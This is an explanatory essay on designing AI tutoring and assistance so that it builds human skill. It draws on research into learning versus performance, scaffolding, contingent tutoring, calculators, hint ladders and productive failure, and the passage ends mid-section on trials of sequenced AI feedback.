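# Designing AI assistance that builds human skill rather than replacing it

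## What it means for help to build skill

Skill-building AI assistance is help that leaves a person better able to do a task without it. Most AI assistants are meant to get the task done. A student who pastes an equation into a chatbot, or a programmer who asks one for working code, gets a result within seconds whether or not they could have produced it alone. Designers who also want the person to learn have drawn on decades of research into human tutors and on older teaching software. Since 2025, AI companies have also offered study settings in which the assistant asks questions and gives guidance before it answers.

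Doing well with help and learning from help are different things, and psychologists had separated them long before chatbots existed.

### Twelve fractions with help, three without

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave 354 people in the United States fifteen fraction problems each, starting with easy ones like 5/6 − 1/3 and working up to problems with three steps. They randomly assigned 191 people to have an AI assistant in a sidebar for the first twelve problems. The assistant used OpenAI's GPT-5, a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to reply in ordinary language). The researchers had preloaded each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The other 163 people worked alone. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did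 the last three problems unaided.

While they had the assistant, people solved more problems and skipped fewer than those working alone. After it was removed, they solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 73% for those who had worked alone throughout. They also skipped more, 20% compared with 11%, although there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

*Assisted performance* is how well a person does while help is available. The last three problems were an *unassisted test*, which researchers give after removing the help to find out what the person has learned. Someone who saw only the first twelve problems would have picked the wrong group as better at fractions.

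The same thing happens without computers. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, reviewed decades of experiments on it. They define learning as a relatively permanent change in behavior or knowledge that survives disuse and carries over to new situations. Performance is what an observer can measure during practice or right after it. It can change when no learning has happened, or stay the same while learning continues. In one classic experiment, rats wandered through a maze for ten days without finding food and seemed to learn little. When the experimenters put food at the end on the eleventh day, the rats' errors dropped almost at once to the level of rats that had found food there from the start.

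AI help is worrying when practice goes well but learning does not. In one experiment that Soderstrom and Bjork describe, students practiced finding the volumes of four kinds of solid, either one kind at a time or all four mixed up. Those who practiced one kind at a time solved more problems during practice, but those who had mixed practice solved more a week later. In another experiment, children who had practiced tossing beanbags at a target from two and four feet later did better at three feet than children who had practiced only at three feet. Learners tend to mistake smooth practice for learning and may come to prefer conditions that teach them less, which is a good reason not to judge a tutor by how much its users like it.

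By these definitions, the fraction experiment measured performance rather than learning. The three test problems came minutes after the other twelve, and Soderstrom and Bjork count what people do immediately after practice as performance too. A test a week later that included some unfamiliar problems would be better evidence of learning.

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, puts the distinction into symbols. Y is the immediate output, such as the essay or the solved problem. K₀ is what the person can do unaided at the start, and K₁ is what the person can do unaided after a period of using the tool, including after a delay and on new problems. Learning is the change between them:

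ΔK = K₁ − K₀

Y can rise whether ΔK is positive, zero or negative. It also matters how ΔK compares with the ΔK the same person would have had by practicing alone. People who practice alone usually improve, so an assistant can leave its users more skilled than they were but less skilled than if they had practiced alone.

### How to read a trial

In a randomized trial, chance decides who gets the help. With enough people, chance spreads talent, schooling and motivation about evenly over the groups, so researchers can credit a later difference to the help. To compare differences across tests with different scales, they divide by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. In the fraction experiment the gap was 16 percentage points and the SD about 38, so the effect was −16/38, or −0.42 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, that puts the middling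 AI user at about the 34th percentile of the people who worked alone. A gain of 0.25 SD would lift a middling student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. (Scores on three problems cannot follow a bell curve very closely, so the 34th is a rough figure.)

Random assignment no longer ensures comparable groups if people are then excluded from them at different rates. Liu and colleagues dropped everyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, because they wanted people who could do basic fractions. But an AI user who couldn't do fractions could pass that filter by copying. Between this rule and an attention check, the control group lost 41 of its 163 members and the AI group lost 6 of 191, so the remaining controls were probably stronger to begin with. The researchers saw the problem and repeated the experiment with 667 people, screening them on a short pretest before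 anyone had the assistant. In this more reliable comparison, the gap shrank to 71% against 77%, or −0.19 SD, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects that fit the data) from −0.36 to −0.03. The difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, was now small enough for chance to explain.

The rerun also includes a comparison between groups that were not randomly assigned. Liu and colleagues asked the people given an AI assistant how they had used it. The 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers went on to solve 65% of the test problems, and the 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. The remaining 12% said they had not used the assistant at all, and they solved 89%. AI use cannot explain why they did better than the control group, who had not used an assistant either. Presumably people who ignore an available assistant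 are more determined, and a similar difference may explain part of the gap between those who asked for hints and those who asked for answers. Asking for answers may well hurt later performance while asking for hints does not, but trials that randomly assign hints or answers, such as one in Turkish high schools, are better evidence on that point.

### Vygotsky's two children

Lev Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist who died in 1934, had a more hopeful view of assisted performance. He objected to tests that measure only what a child can do alone. He gave the example of two ten-year-olds who, working alone, both solve problems at the level of an eight-year-old. When an examiner helps them, for instance by asking a leading question or starting a solution for the child to finish, one can handle problems meant for twelve-year-olds and the other only problems meant for nine-year-olds. Vygotsky denied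 that these children were at the same mental age.

He called the difference the *zone of proximal development*. It is the distance between the level at which a child solves problems independently and the level the child reaches under adult guidance or together with more capable peers. In his example, the zone spans four years for one child and one year for the other.

Vygotsky treated assisted performance as a forecast of what the child would soon do alone, but in the fraction experiment it did not predict this. The two are compatible because the help differed in how much of the work it left to the learner. Vygotsky's examiner left part of each problem to the child, and children differed in what they could do with the same help. An assistant that hands over finished solutions can bring almost anyone to a perfect score, so that score can't be used to predict what a particular person can do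 alone.

In *The Zone of Proximal Development in Vygotsky's Analysis of Learning and Instruction*, Seth Chaiklin (2003) argued that Vygotsky was writing about the development of the whole child from one age period to the next. In his reading, the zone consists of the mental functions that are maturing and that the next period requires. Most people who cite the zone today use it as a rule for picking tasks, in which the learner gets help with something a little too hard to do alone. Chaiklin objected that this is not Vygotsky's theory. Later users assumed that any skill, from fractions to swimming, has a zone, and that what mattered most was a more competent helper. Chaiklin proposed keeping the term for what Vygotsky meant by it and finding other names for help with a particular skill.

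Vygotsky's own words give the objection some support. In the passages in New Learning Online's *Vygotsky on the Zone of Proximal Development*, he argues that development lags behind learning and that this lag produces the zones. On this account, a child who has just mastered the four operations of arithmetic has only begun the development that arithmetic makes possible. This is a claim about how minds grow over years, and using it to set the difficulty of the next exercise leaves most of it out. In 2017, Nikolai Veresov found in *ZBR and ZPD* (the Russian and English initials for the zone) that Chaiklin's plea had made very little difference.

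Nearly everyone who designs tutoring software still uses "zone of proximal development" loosely, to mean the range of tasks a learner can do with help but not yet alone. This loose sense is useful, but Vygotsky's theory doesn't support it, so a designer who claims that tasks in this range teach best needs other evidence.

### A pyramid of twenty-one blocks

The other half of the vocabulary comes from *The Role of Tutoring in Problem Solving* (David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross, 1976), in which a tutor helped thirty children aged three to five build a pyramid from twenty-one wooden blocks. The blocks join by pegs into square layers, which must be stacked in order of size. Few small children can do this alone. The tutor let each child do as much as possible, tried spoken help before touching the blocks, and chose her next step based on whether the child had succeeded or failed.

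From these sessions the three psychologists drew up a list of six things a tutor does. Barbara Rogoff restated them in 1990 in a passage that *Scaffolding Principles (by Bruner and his colleagues)* reproduces:

- winning the child's interest in the task
- simplifying it, so that the child has fewer steps to manage and can recognize when a piece fits
- keeping the child after the goal
- pointing out where what the child has made differs from a correct solution
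- controlling frustration and risk
- demonstrating an idealized version of the step

Half of the list is about keeping a child willing, which designers of tutoring software can easily forget when they are thinking about hints. In his 2002 keynote, *The Why? What? When? and How of Tutoring*, Wood recalls mothers who simplified the task just by resting a hand over a block, so that their child would stop fussing with it and attend to something more useful.

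Wood, Bruner and Ross also thought that learners have to understand a solution before they can produce one. A child who cannot tell a good pyramid from a bad one cannot use the tutor's corrections. Wood came back to this in the keynote, where he said that the right problem for learners is one whose solution they can just begin to recognize but cannot yet produce.

They called the whole process *scaffolding*, after the temporary frame builders put up around a wall. The help lets a learner do what would otherwise be "beyond his unassisted efforts" and is removed afterwards. The word is theirs, not Vygotsky's. Carl Hendrick, in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, notes that the early scaffolding work did not cite Vygotsky, and that educators merged scaffolding with his ideas after *Mind in Society*, a collection of Vygotsky's writings, came out in English in 1978. The ideas are similar, though.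 Maybin, Mercer and Stierer (1992), in *"Scaffolding" Learning in the Classroom*, quote Bruner on the tutor as a kind of borrowed consciousness, which serves the learner "until such time as the learner is able to master his own action".

The 1976 study described one tutor and did not compare her with other tutors. It could suggest what good tutoring consists of, but could not show that her kind of tutoring teaches more than another kind.

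### Does contingent help teach more?

David Wood went on to test that with Heather Wood and David Middleton in 1978. They used the pyramid again and ranked the tutor's possible moves by how much of the next step each one takes over. Wood gives the scale in his keynote:

| Level | What the tutor does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Makes a general remark, such as "you have a go" |
| 2 | Names something specific to do or look for, such as the next biggest blocks |
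| 3 | Says it and also points |
| 4 | Prepares the next step, or narrows it to a choice between two |
| 5 | Does the step while the child watches |

In *contingent help*, the tutor moves along this scale by a rule. If the child fails, the tutor offers more help at once, and if the child succeeds, the tutor offers less the next time. Wood and Wood, who later programmed the rule into an algebra tutor, add in *Help seeking, learning and contingent tutoring* (1999) that a human tutor following it will give the answer or perform the step after about three increasingly explicit cues have failed.

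The 1978 experiment compared four styles of teaching, with eight children in each group. One style relied on demonstration, another on talk, a third, called "swing", switched between minimal and maximal help, and the fourth was contingent. When the children later tried the pyramid alone, the contingent group did far better than the others. According to Hendrick, the reported effects were between 3.25 and 5.69 standard deviations. Even the smallest effect would put the average child in the contingent group above 99.9% of the children in a comparison group, which is hard to believe of any teaching method.

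In 2002 Wood could point to about twenty studies of scaffolding and contingent tutoring that he thought supported the idea. Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues (2025) were the first to repeat the 1978 experiment itself, with 285 three-year-olds, in *What it takes to tutor*. They preregistered the study, publicly fixing their hypotheses and analysis before they collected data. They used the same four tutoring styles, and their tutors followed the instructions about as faithfully as the original ones (68.9% of the time against 70%). The children in the contingent group did no better on their own than the other children.

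Hendrick finds that three of the four groups had similar results in both experiments. The exception is the contingent group, whose eight children in 1978 attempted the task far more often than those in the replication. The whole effect could have arisen because chance put eight unusually eager children in that group.

This is strong evidence against the rule, since a large, careful experiment should outweigh a tiny one. It is more limited evidence against scaffolding, because every child in the replication had an attentive adult giving some form of help. The experiment showed that adjusting help step by step gained nothing over the alternatives, but it did not test whether help beats no help. The children were also three years old, and Nienke Smit, the lead author, suspects that many could not keep their attention on a shared task for long enough. The same rule might do more for a fourteen-year-old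 learning algebra. Still, the children whose tutor simply demonstrated did as well as those whose tutor held back, which casts doubt on the belief that showing the solution ruins learning.

By the time of the keynote, Wood himself had doubts about the part of the rule that covers when to step in. "I used to think this was a relatively straightforward issue, but not anymore," he said. He also conceded that highly contingent tutoring is rare in ordinary life and that some children learn a great deal without it. He thought such tutoring mattered mainly for people who are struggling.

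### Three marks, and an assistant with none of them

As the term spread, people began to call almost any support scaffolding, even support that nobody ever withdrew. Janneke van de Pol, Monique Volman and Jos Beishuizen (2010) reviewed a decade of research in *Scaffolding in Teacher–Student Interaction* and identified three features that distinguish scaffolding from other support. *Contingency* means that the helper finds out what the learner can currently do and fits the help to it. *Fading* means that the helper gradually reduces the help as the learner's skill grows. *Transfer of responsibility* means that the learner takes over more and more of the task, including its decisions, until the helper has nothing left to do. Fading and transfer usually go together, but fading can happen without transfer. If a tutor says less and the learner does not take over what the tutor stopped doing, that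 part of the work goes undone.

These marks define scaffolding but do not prove that it works. (Van de Pol also co-wrote the failed replication.) Designers can use them to describe a piece of AI help without waiting for a trial of it.

Used the way most people said they used it, the sidebar in the fraction experiment did not give contingent help. A person who had tried a problem three times and a person who had not read it could type the same word and get the same solution. A contingent tutor might also have given that solution, but only after seeing smaller help fail. The sidebar's help also did not fade. It was as complete on the twelfth problem as on the first, and then it stopped all at once. Nor did responsibility shift to the person. The assistant did all the arithmetic, and the person only asked and copied, however many problems went by.

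A user can make up for some of this by asking for a hint, trying again, and asking for less help next time. The people who asked for hints in the second experiment did part of this. But the learner then has to manage the tutoring as well as learn the fractions. Wood and Wood cite studies of face-to-face tutoring in which lower-achieving learners were less likely to notice that they needed help and more reluctant to ask for it.

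## Choosing which skills to build and which to hand over

A student who writes a history essay with an AI assistant could practice finding sources, judging them, building an argument, spelling, and formatting footnotes. Nobody has time to practice all of these at once, and few people would tolerate an assistant that required it. So before working out how to give and withdraw help, a designer has to decide which skills the assistant should help build and which it can take over.

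### With the tool and after it

*Partners in Cognition* (Salomon, Perkins and Globerson, 1991) offers two terms for this choice. *Effects with* a technology occur while a person works with it, and *effects of* a technology are the changes that remain when the person works without it. Salomon's *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies* gives the example of a pianist using a metronome. Playing more rhythmically while it ticks is an effect with the metronome, and playing more rhythmically after switching it off is an effect of it.

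Assisted performance measures effects with a tool, and an unassisted test measures effects of it.

Salomon and colleagues argued that effects with a tool and effects of a tool both depend on the person's mindful engagement. That was easier to believe in 1991, when software could do little for someone who wasn't thinking about the task. People in the fraction experiment could get perfect answers by typing one word, so effects with a tool no longer require much engagement, though effects of a tool probably still do.

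Educators also disagree about which effects to aim for. *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments* contrasts a traditional view with a socio-cultural one. In the traditional view, students should leave with abilities they can apply elsewhere. In the socio-cultural view, the value lies in what happens while students solve problems together and with their tools. By that standard, a class that does excellent work with a tool may have achieved what its teacher wanted, even if nobody could repeat the work without it.

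### Stairs, chairs and planes

In *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, Pea (2004) considered support that nobody means to withdraw. Stairs help people reach the upper floors of a building and planes help them cross mountains, but nobody expects people to learn to do without them. Pea called this kind of support *distributed intelligence* rather than scaffolding, because the ability to do the task belongs to the person and the tools together.

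Pea did not consider permanent support inferior to support that fades. Scientists who use software to visualize the climate or analyze a census could not do that work without it, and nobody expects them to. Pea jokingly imagined a history in which educators had designed the personal computer and insisted that its help fade until users could run their simulations without it. He called fading a "somewhat Puritanical" idea where people can count on having their tools.

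Pea objected to designers who did not make this choice. Reviewing articles on software for school science, he found no accounts of fading and no results showing what students could do once the software was gone. One program, Animal Landlord, had students watch videos of animals and record their observations separately from their interpretations. Pea wanted to know whether students would still keep the two apart without the software requiring it. If not, they might resemble Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from its owner. A designer may be right to make a support permanent, but good work done with it is then not evidence of learning.

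To decide whether a support should fade, Pea proposed weighing the risk of losing it against the effort of learning to manage without it. He gave no formula, but the comparison amounts roughly to building the skill when

p × L > C

where p is the chance that the person will someday need the skill without the tool, L is what they lose if they don't have it, and C is the cost of learning it and keeping it up. Pea expected constant internet access to change people's assumptions about p, and it has. But the formula counts only the value of a skill when the tool is missing. A skill can also be useful while the tool is working, because the person needs it to learn something else or to notice the tool's mistakes.

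### What calculators did to arithmetic

Schools have argued over calculators for decades. One writer in a National Council of Teachers of Mathematics publication proposed giving up paper-and-pencil arithmetic. The writer admitted that this might "seem peculiarly perverse" when American students were doing badly in an international comparison and others wanted to ban calculators from elementary schools.

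Researchers have compared classes taught with and without calculators. Some of their tests allowed calculators and others did not, so the results cover how students performed both with the tool and without it. *The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance*, a 1980 review of thirty-four studies, reported that students who had used calculators in class were better at computation, especially when they could also use them in the test. It found little sign that they understood the concepts better. The typical study compared only one or a few classes on each side, so one good teacher could have changed its result.

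Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart published a meta-analysis of 79 studies of calculator use in 1986. Students scored much higher on tests that allowed calculators. On tests that did not, average students who had used calculators alongside ordinary lessons did at least as well as those who had not, except in fourth grade, where calculator use hurt basic skills. Children of nine or ten may still need the practice that a calculator replaces, though a bad result in only one of so many grades could also be chance.

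Ellington's 2000 dissertation, *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes*, supervised by Dessart, was a meta-analysis of fifty-three studies. In the article that followed in 2003, Ellington reported that students improved at both computation and problem solving when calculators were used in teaching and tests. When the tests excluded calculators, the results were mixed, but calculator use had not held students back.

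Calculators mostly had large effects while students were using them and did little harm afterwards. This is good evidence for allowing them in classes that also teach arithmetic, but much weaker evidence for no longer teaching arithmetic, because most of these students were still learning to calculate by hand. The evidence also doesn't carry over easily to AI. A student with a calculator still has to work out whether a word problem calls for multiplication or division, whereas a language model can solve the whole problem.

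No trial can settle whether long division is worth a child's time. Pea thought research could help people decide which supports should fade and which should stay, but he thought the choice depended partly on cultural values.

### When a skill is worth building

The strongest reason to build a skill is that other skills depend on it. To add 1/x + 1/(x + 1) in algebra, a student has to find a common denominator, just as with ordinary fractions, and the teacher will assume the student already knows how. Someone who always handed fractions to an assistant has to learn two things at once. Teachers can overuse this argument, since almost everyone thinks their own subject is fundamental. A designer should look for evidence that people who lack the skill have more trouble learning the next one.

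People also need some skill in work they have to check. An accountant who signs a company's accounts is responsible for them even if an AI prepared them, and has to notice if the AI counted an invoice twice. This takes less skill than preparing the accounts quickly and accurately by hand. Wood, Bruner and Ross thought that learners can recognize a good solution before they can produce one, so a designer might help people learn to check the work and let the AI do most of it. It is less clear how well people can learn to check work they have never done, so an accountant in training should probably prepare some accounts unaided.

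Not all reliance calls for this kind of checking. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values and behavior the AI company Anthropic wants from its Claude models, compares AI with a good doctor or an encyclopedia, which people reasonably depend on without being able to verify what they are told. It treats such dependence as healthy if the source is reliable and people would trust it less if it became unreliable. An assistant's track record may be enough for someone looking up a spelling, but the accountant needs to know whether this particular set of accounts is right, which a good average doesn't establish.

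Another concern, raised by Pea, is that the tool may be unavailable when it matters. A hiker who relies on a phone for directions may never need to read a paper map, but if the battery dies in the mountains, being unable to read one could be very dangerous. Someone who uses a phone only to find cafés can safely skip learning to read a map. Learning a skill once may not be enough, since people such as doctors and programmers can lose skills they stop using. A society may also need some people to keep skills that few have a personal reason to keep.

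What the person wants matters too. Someone who asks for a Portuguese translation of a letter to a landlord may want only the letter. But if they are moving to Lisbon and hope to talk to their neighbors, having every letter translated deprives them of practice they would have valued. A person's wishes should count most when only they bear the consequences. The accountant may have no interest in bookkeeping, but the company's investors still need someone to catch the error.

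### Reliance that a person would endorse

Anthropic's constitution for Claude treats reliance on Claude as acceptable if it is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code, for instance, might not want to learn how to write it. The situation is different if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that relying on Claude is not in their interest.

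The document also warns against the opposite mistake. It calls paternalism and moralizing disrespectful, and it tells Claude not to assume too much about what a user "really" wants. Claude should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

The test sensibly allows two people to get different help with the same request. But it depends on knowing something about them, and most people don't state their aims when they ask for help. "Fix this function" could come from a professional with a deadline or a student with an exam on Friday. Sometimes the request looks like homework, or a company that built a teaching product on Claude has told the model that its users are students. Without such clues, the model has to guess what a stranger would think after reflecting on a matter they may never have considered.

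When an assistant misjudges whether a user wants to learn, the mistake is easier to notice if the user only wanted the work done. A professional who gets a lesson instead of working code is annoyed at once and can say so. A student who needed the lesson is likely to be pleased with working code, and may not discover what they failed to learn until the exam. A developer who judges an assistant by its users' immediate reactions will therefore hear more about unwanted lessons than about missed ones.

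Asking people directly solves only part of the problem. They can usually say whether they want to learn, but Soderstrom and Bjork found that they are worse at telling whether they are learning. A student might sincerely endorse regularly getting finished answers because they think they are learning from them. An endorsement doesn't count for much unless the person knows how relying on the AI is likely to affect their skill.

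People's behavior is also a poor guide to which skills they want to build. Some of the people who mainly asked for answers in the second fraction experiment might have regretted it if they had seen their later scores. Others may not have wanted to get better at fractions, so copying the answers was reasonable for them.

A general assistant should probably do what people ask by default, but if someone seems to be trying to learn, it should first ask whether they want the answer or want to work it out. A professional could answer that in a few seconds, and it could give a student the chance to practice.

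### A nursing student and a bottle of medicine

Suppose a nursing student is learning to calculate doses with an AI assistant. A doctor has ordered 20 milligrams of a medicine per kilogram of body weight for a child who weighs 20 kilograms. The bottle contains 250 milligrams in every 5 milliliters.

- Dose: 20 mg/kg × 20 kg = 400 mg
- Concentration: 250 mg ÷ 5 mL = 50 mg/mL
- Volume to give: 400 mg ÷ 50 mg/mL = 8 mL

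The designer can sort the work into skills for the nurse to build, with help that fades; tasks the nurse and the software will always share; and tasks to hand over to the software.

| Subtask | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Converting units, such as grams to milligrams | Build | Later steps rest on it, and a slip can change the dose a thousandfold |
| Setting up the calculation | Build | Without this, she cannot tell whether an AI has solved the right problem |
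| Doing the arithmetic | Hand over to a calculator | Calculators are reliable and cheap, and she can estimate the result |
| Judging whether 8 mL is plausible | Build | She has to notice if a screen shows 80 mL |
| Checking the safe range and the child's other medicines | Share | Software can search more than anyone can remember, but she has to decide whether to question the order |

The student may say that she only wants to get through her shift. That might justify handing over the whole calculation if it were for a hobby, but here a mistake would harm the child. Askell and colleagues also want Claude to consider the wellbeing of people outside the conversation, so even under Anthropic's approach, her endorsement would not be enough to justify handing it over.

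Handing over the arithmetic is the most debatable of these decisions. If her licensing exam forbids calculators, or she expects to work where she may not have one, she should learn to do it by hand and spend less time on something else.

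## Deciding how much help to give and when

Suppose the nursing student has worked out that the child needs 400 milligrams of the medicine, but doesn't know what to do next. An assistant could tell her to give 8 milliliters, tell her to divide 400 by 50, ask her how many milligrams are in each milliliter, or leave her to think. She loses the practice if it tells her too much, but she may waste an evening on one problem or give up if it tells her too little.

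Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who study tutoring software, named this the *assistance dilemma* in 2007 and called it a fundamental open problem in the science of instruction. *Assistance dilemma*, from the Pittsburgh research center LearnLab, connects it with a long dispute in education between people who want more direct instruction and drill and people who want students to discover more for themselves. LearnLab hopes to find out how much help is best for a particular goal and for what a student already knows. It does not expect research to prove either side right.

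Pavlik and Koedinger, in *Generalizing the Assistance Formula*, build on an attempt to put the trade-off into numbers. In its basic form, the amount a student learns per minute of practice is

(P × Sb + (1 − P) × Fb) ÷ (P × Sc + (1 − P) × Fc)

P is the chance that the student succeeds. Sb and Fb are how much the student learns from success and from failure, and Sc and Fc are how many minutes each takes. More help raises P, but it usually lowers Sb, because people learn less from a success that was mostly someone else's work.

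In a hypothetical example, a success takes two minutes, and teaches three units without help but only one with help. A failure takes five minutes and teaches half a unit either way.

| Student | Chance of success alone | Chance with help | Learning per minute alone | Learning per minute with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 10% | 80% | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Advanced | 80% | 95% | 0.96 | 0.45 |

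The same help roughly doubles what the beginner learns per minute and halves what the advanced student learns. Designers can rarely measure these quantities and have to guess most of them, but the formula still explains why no single amount of help suits everyone.

### Following one equation

A *tutoring system* is software from before language models that follows a learner's steps and gives feedback and hints. *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* (VanLehn, 2006) describes several, including the Algebra Cognitive Tutor, the most widely used at the time. High school classes typically used it two days a week.

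Take the equation 2.3x − 19.01 = 23.44, slightly simplified from one of VanLehn's examples. A student might solve it in three lines:

- 2.3x = 23.44 + 19.01
- 2.3x = 42.45
- x = 18.46

Each line is a step, and the software can check it as soon as the student enters it because it has already solved the problem in every acceptable way. It does this with rules that represent the algebra a student should know. It also has some deliberately faulty rules, which produce common mistakes. If the student types 2.3x = 23.44 − 19.01, the software immediately marks the line wrong. If a faulty rule produced that line, the student also gets a message about that mistake.

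The designer has to choose how much the feedback reveals. If a student enters 18.45 as the final answer, the software could point out that the student may have rounded incorrectly, or just tell the student to look for an error. VanLehn suggests the vaguer message when designers think students can and should find rounding errors themselves.

A student who doesn't know what to type can ask for a hint. The Algebra Cognitive Tutor also offers one after two wrong attempts in a row. The hints form a *hint ladder*, a fixed series that runs from a vague pointer to the full answer. For the first line of this equation, the ladder might be:

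1. Look at the −19.01 on the left side.
2. To undo a subtraction, add the same number to both sides.
3. Write 2.3x = 23.44 + 19.01.

In LearnLab's *Hint sequence*, the student clicks a button for a more specific hint or goes back to the problem. The last hint, known as the bottom-out hint, gives away the answer to the step. Designers include it on purpose. Wood's contingent tutor also gave the answer after about three cues had failed, since a student who still can't do the step gains little from more hints about it. And the student in this example still has two lines to write. (Some students click straight through to the last hint, which is a separate problem.)

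Other tutoring systems time their help differently. Andes, which teaches physics, colors each step green or red at once but gives a hint only when the student asks. SQL-Tutor, which teaches students to write database queries, gives no feedback until the student submits an answer. Sherlock, which trained Air Force technicians to find faults in electronic equipment, interrupted only if a step would have seriously damaged the equipment or injured the student. Students could ask for hints along the way, and in a review afterwards they could compare their steps with an expert's. VanLehn notes that human tutors often split their help similarly. During the problem they may only flag an error, then give the answer if the student can't fix it. They explain the error once the problem is finished.

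Hints may do more to save time than to increase learning. *Student Log-Data from a Randomized Evaluation of Educational Technology* (2018) describes a 1995 experiment in which only some students could ask their tutoring system for hints. Those students finished the lesson faster, but the researchers detected no effect on how much they learned. Saving time is still useful because students can spend it on another lesson.

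### What happened to "two sigma"

In 1984, the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that students with a personal tutor scored about two standard deviations higher than students in an ordinary class. The average tutored student did better than about 98% of the class. This "two sigma" effect became the usual argument for building software that tutors like a person.

*Intelligent Tutoring Systems* gives the main figures from VanLehn's 2011 review of tutoring experiments. Human tutors raised scores by 0.79 SD compared with no tutoring. That would lift an average student to about the 79th percentile, a large gain but less than half of the one Bloom reported. Software that responded to each step did almost as well, raising scores by 0.76 SD. Software that responded only to the final answer raised them by 0.31 SD.

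Bloom's tutored students also had to show that they had mastered each unit before starting the next, while students in the ordinary class did not. Bloom reported that classes that followed this rule without personal tutors gained about one standard deviation, so perhaps half of the two-sigma gain came from the rule. The rest is close to VanLehn's average for human tutors.

The gap between step-based and answer-based software is more useful to a designer. VanLehn (2008) had described the two as nearly identical loops. In answer-based software, the student enters an answer and gets hints until it is right. Step-based software repeats this for every step. If a student solves the equation on paper and types in 1.93, answer-based software receives only that number. It might match 1.93 to the mistake of subtracting 19.01 instead of adding it, but most wrong numbers could come from many different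 mistakes. When the software can't identify the mistake, the student has to search the whole solution for it.

VanLehn found that learning gains increased as help moved from answers to steps, then leveled off. He had expected them to keep increasing as help became more fine-grained, up to free conversation. In a later review, *What Do Human Tutors Do?*, he concluded that human tutors and step-based tutoring systems behave quite similarly and are about equally effective. This should temper expectations of chatbots, whose main advantage over older software is that they can converse about anything. A chatbot may help students more by asking to see their working than by conversing well, because if it sees only a final answer, it has as little to go on as answer-based software.

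These averages come from different experiments, with different subjects and tests, so 0.79 and 0.76 are effectively the same. A test that closely follows what the software taught will favor the software. *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2016) combined 50 evaluations and reported a median gain of 0.66 SD, but the gain depended heavily on whether researchers used a standardized or locally developed test.

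### Showing first or trying first

A hint ladder makes the student try before getting any help. Many psychologists think beginners should instead start by studying *worked examples*, which are problems printed with their full solutions. John Sweller's explanation is that working memory can hold only a few things at a time. A beginner who is trying to isolate x has to keep track of the goal, the current line and several possible moves, which leaves little attention for learning the method. Someone reading a solution can give the method their full attention.

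In the 2006 article *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work*, Paul Kirschner, Sweller and Richard Clark argued that half a century of experiments favored strong guidance for anyone without much prior knowledge. They also argued that advocates of discovery learning, problem-based learning and inquiry learning had ignored this evidence.

Slava Kalyuga and colleagues in Sweller's research group (2001) taught trade apprentices to write programs for relay circuits. At first, the apprentices learned more from worked examples than from solving problems. As they gained experience, this advantage disappeared and then reversed, which psychologists call the *expertise reversal effect*. An apprentice who already has a method learns nothing from reading someone else's, but still has to work out how the two match. The beginner and the advanced student in the table above differ in the same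 way.

In a 2007 reply to Kirschner and colleagues, Cindy Hmelo-Silver, Ravit Duncan and Clark Chinn agreed that beginners need guidance but argued that problem-based and inquiry learning provide it. Medical students in a problem-based course start with a patient's symptoms instead of a lecture, but a facilitator questions their reasoning, the materials direct their attention, and a teacher may give a short lecture when students need one. On this view, Kirschner and colleagues had good evidence against leaving students alone with a problem, but wrongly applied it to courses that guide them.

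Even when both sides accept guidance, they disagree about whether the explanation should come before the student's first attempt. Manu Kapur's experiments on *productive failure* test this. In one of his lessons, students who have never heard of standard deviation get the yearly goals of several soccer players and have to invent a way to measure each player's consistency. They nearly always fail to find the standard formula. The teacher then compares their ideas with the formula and explains why it works. Another class gets the same explanation first and does the problems afterwards.

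In 2021, Tanmay Sinha and Kapur published a meta-analysis of 53 studies that made such comparisons. Students who tried first did better by 0.36 SD on average, and by up to 0.58 SD when the lesson closely followed Kapur's design. For children in second to fifth grade, the results favored explaining first. Kapur developed productive failure, so he is not a neutral judge of it, but the analysis is more credible because it includes a result that limits his method to older students.

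Studies of productive failure don't support keeping answers from students for long. Both classes get a full explanation from a teacher, and the only difference is whether it comes before or after they try the problems. Kapur's tasks also differ from Sweller's. A student who doesn't know what standard deviation is can still propose subtracting the lowest score from the highest and learn from seeing why that fails, but there is nothing to try for someone who has never seen a relay program. Failing is more likely to be productive when the student can make a sensible attempt and the lesson is about a concept rather than a fixed procedure.

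Studies of small children building with blocks conflict on how much help to give. According to VanLehn and colleagues (2007), Wood and Middleton found in 1975 that children learned most from tutors who gave them just enough information to move forward. Three tutors only showed the child how to put everything together and then asked the child to do the same, with results Wood and Middleton called "disastrous". But in the much larger replication by Smit and colleagues, children who watched a demonstration did as well as the others, which fits Sinha and Kapur's finding for young children.

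### Trials with language models

In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford reviewed the strongest studies of AI in education and found conflicting results among those on the timing of help. Several seem to show that withholding help is a mistake.

*Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of a hint ladder. The researchers randomly assigned 199 American college students, recruited online, to one of two kinds of feedback from GPT-5. The students did eight multiple-choice and five open-ended tasks as they studied when pictures help people learn from text. One group got the correct answer, an explanation and suggestions after every submission. The other got encouragement and hints after a first mistake, and the answer with an explanation only if they failed again.

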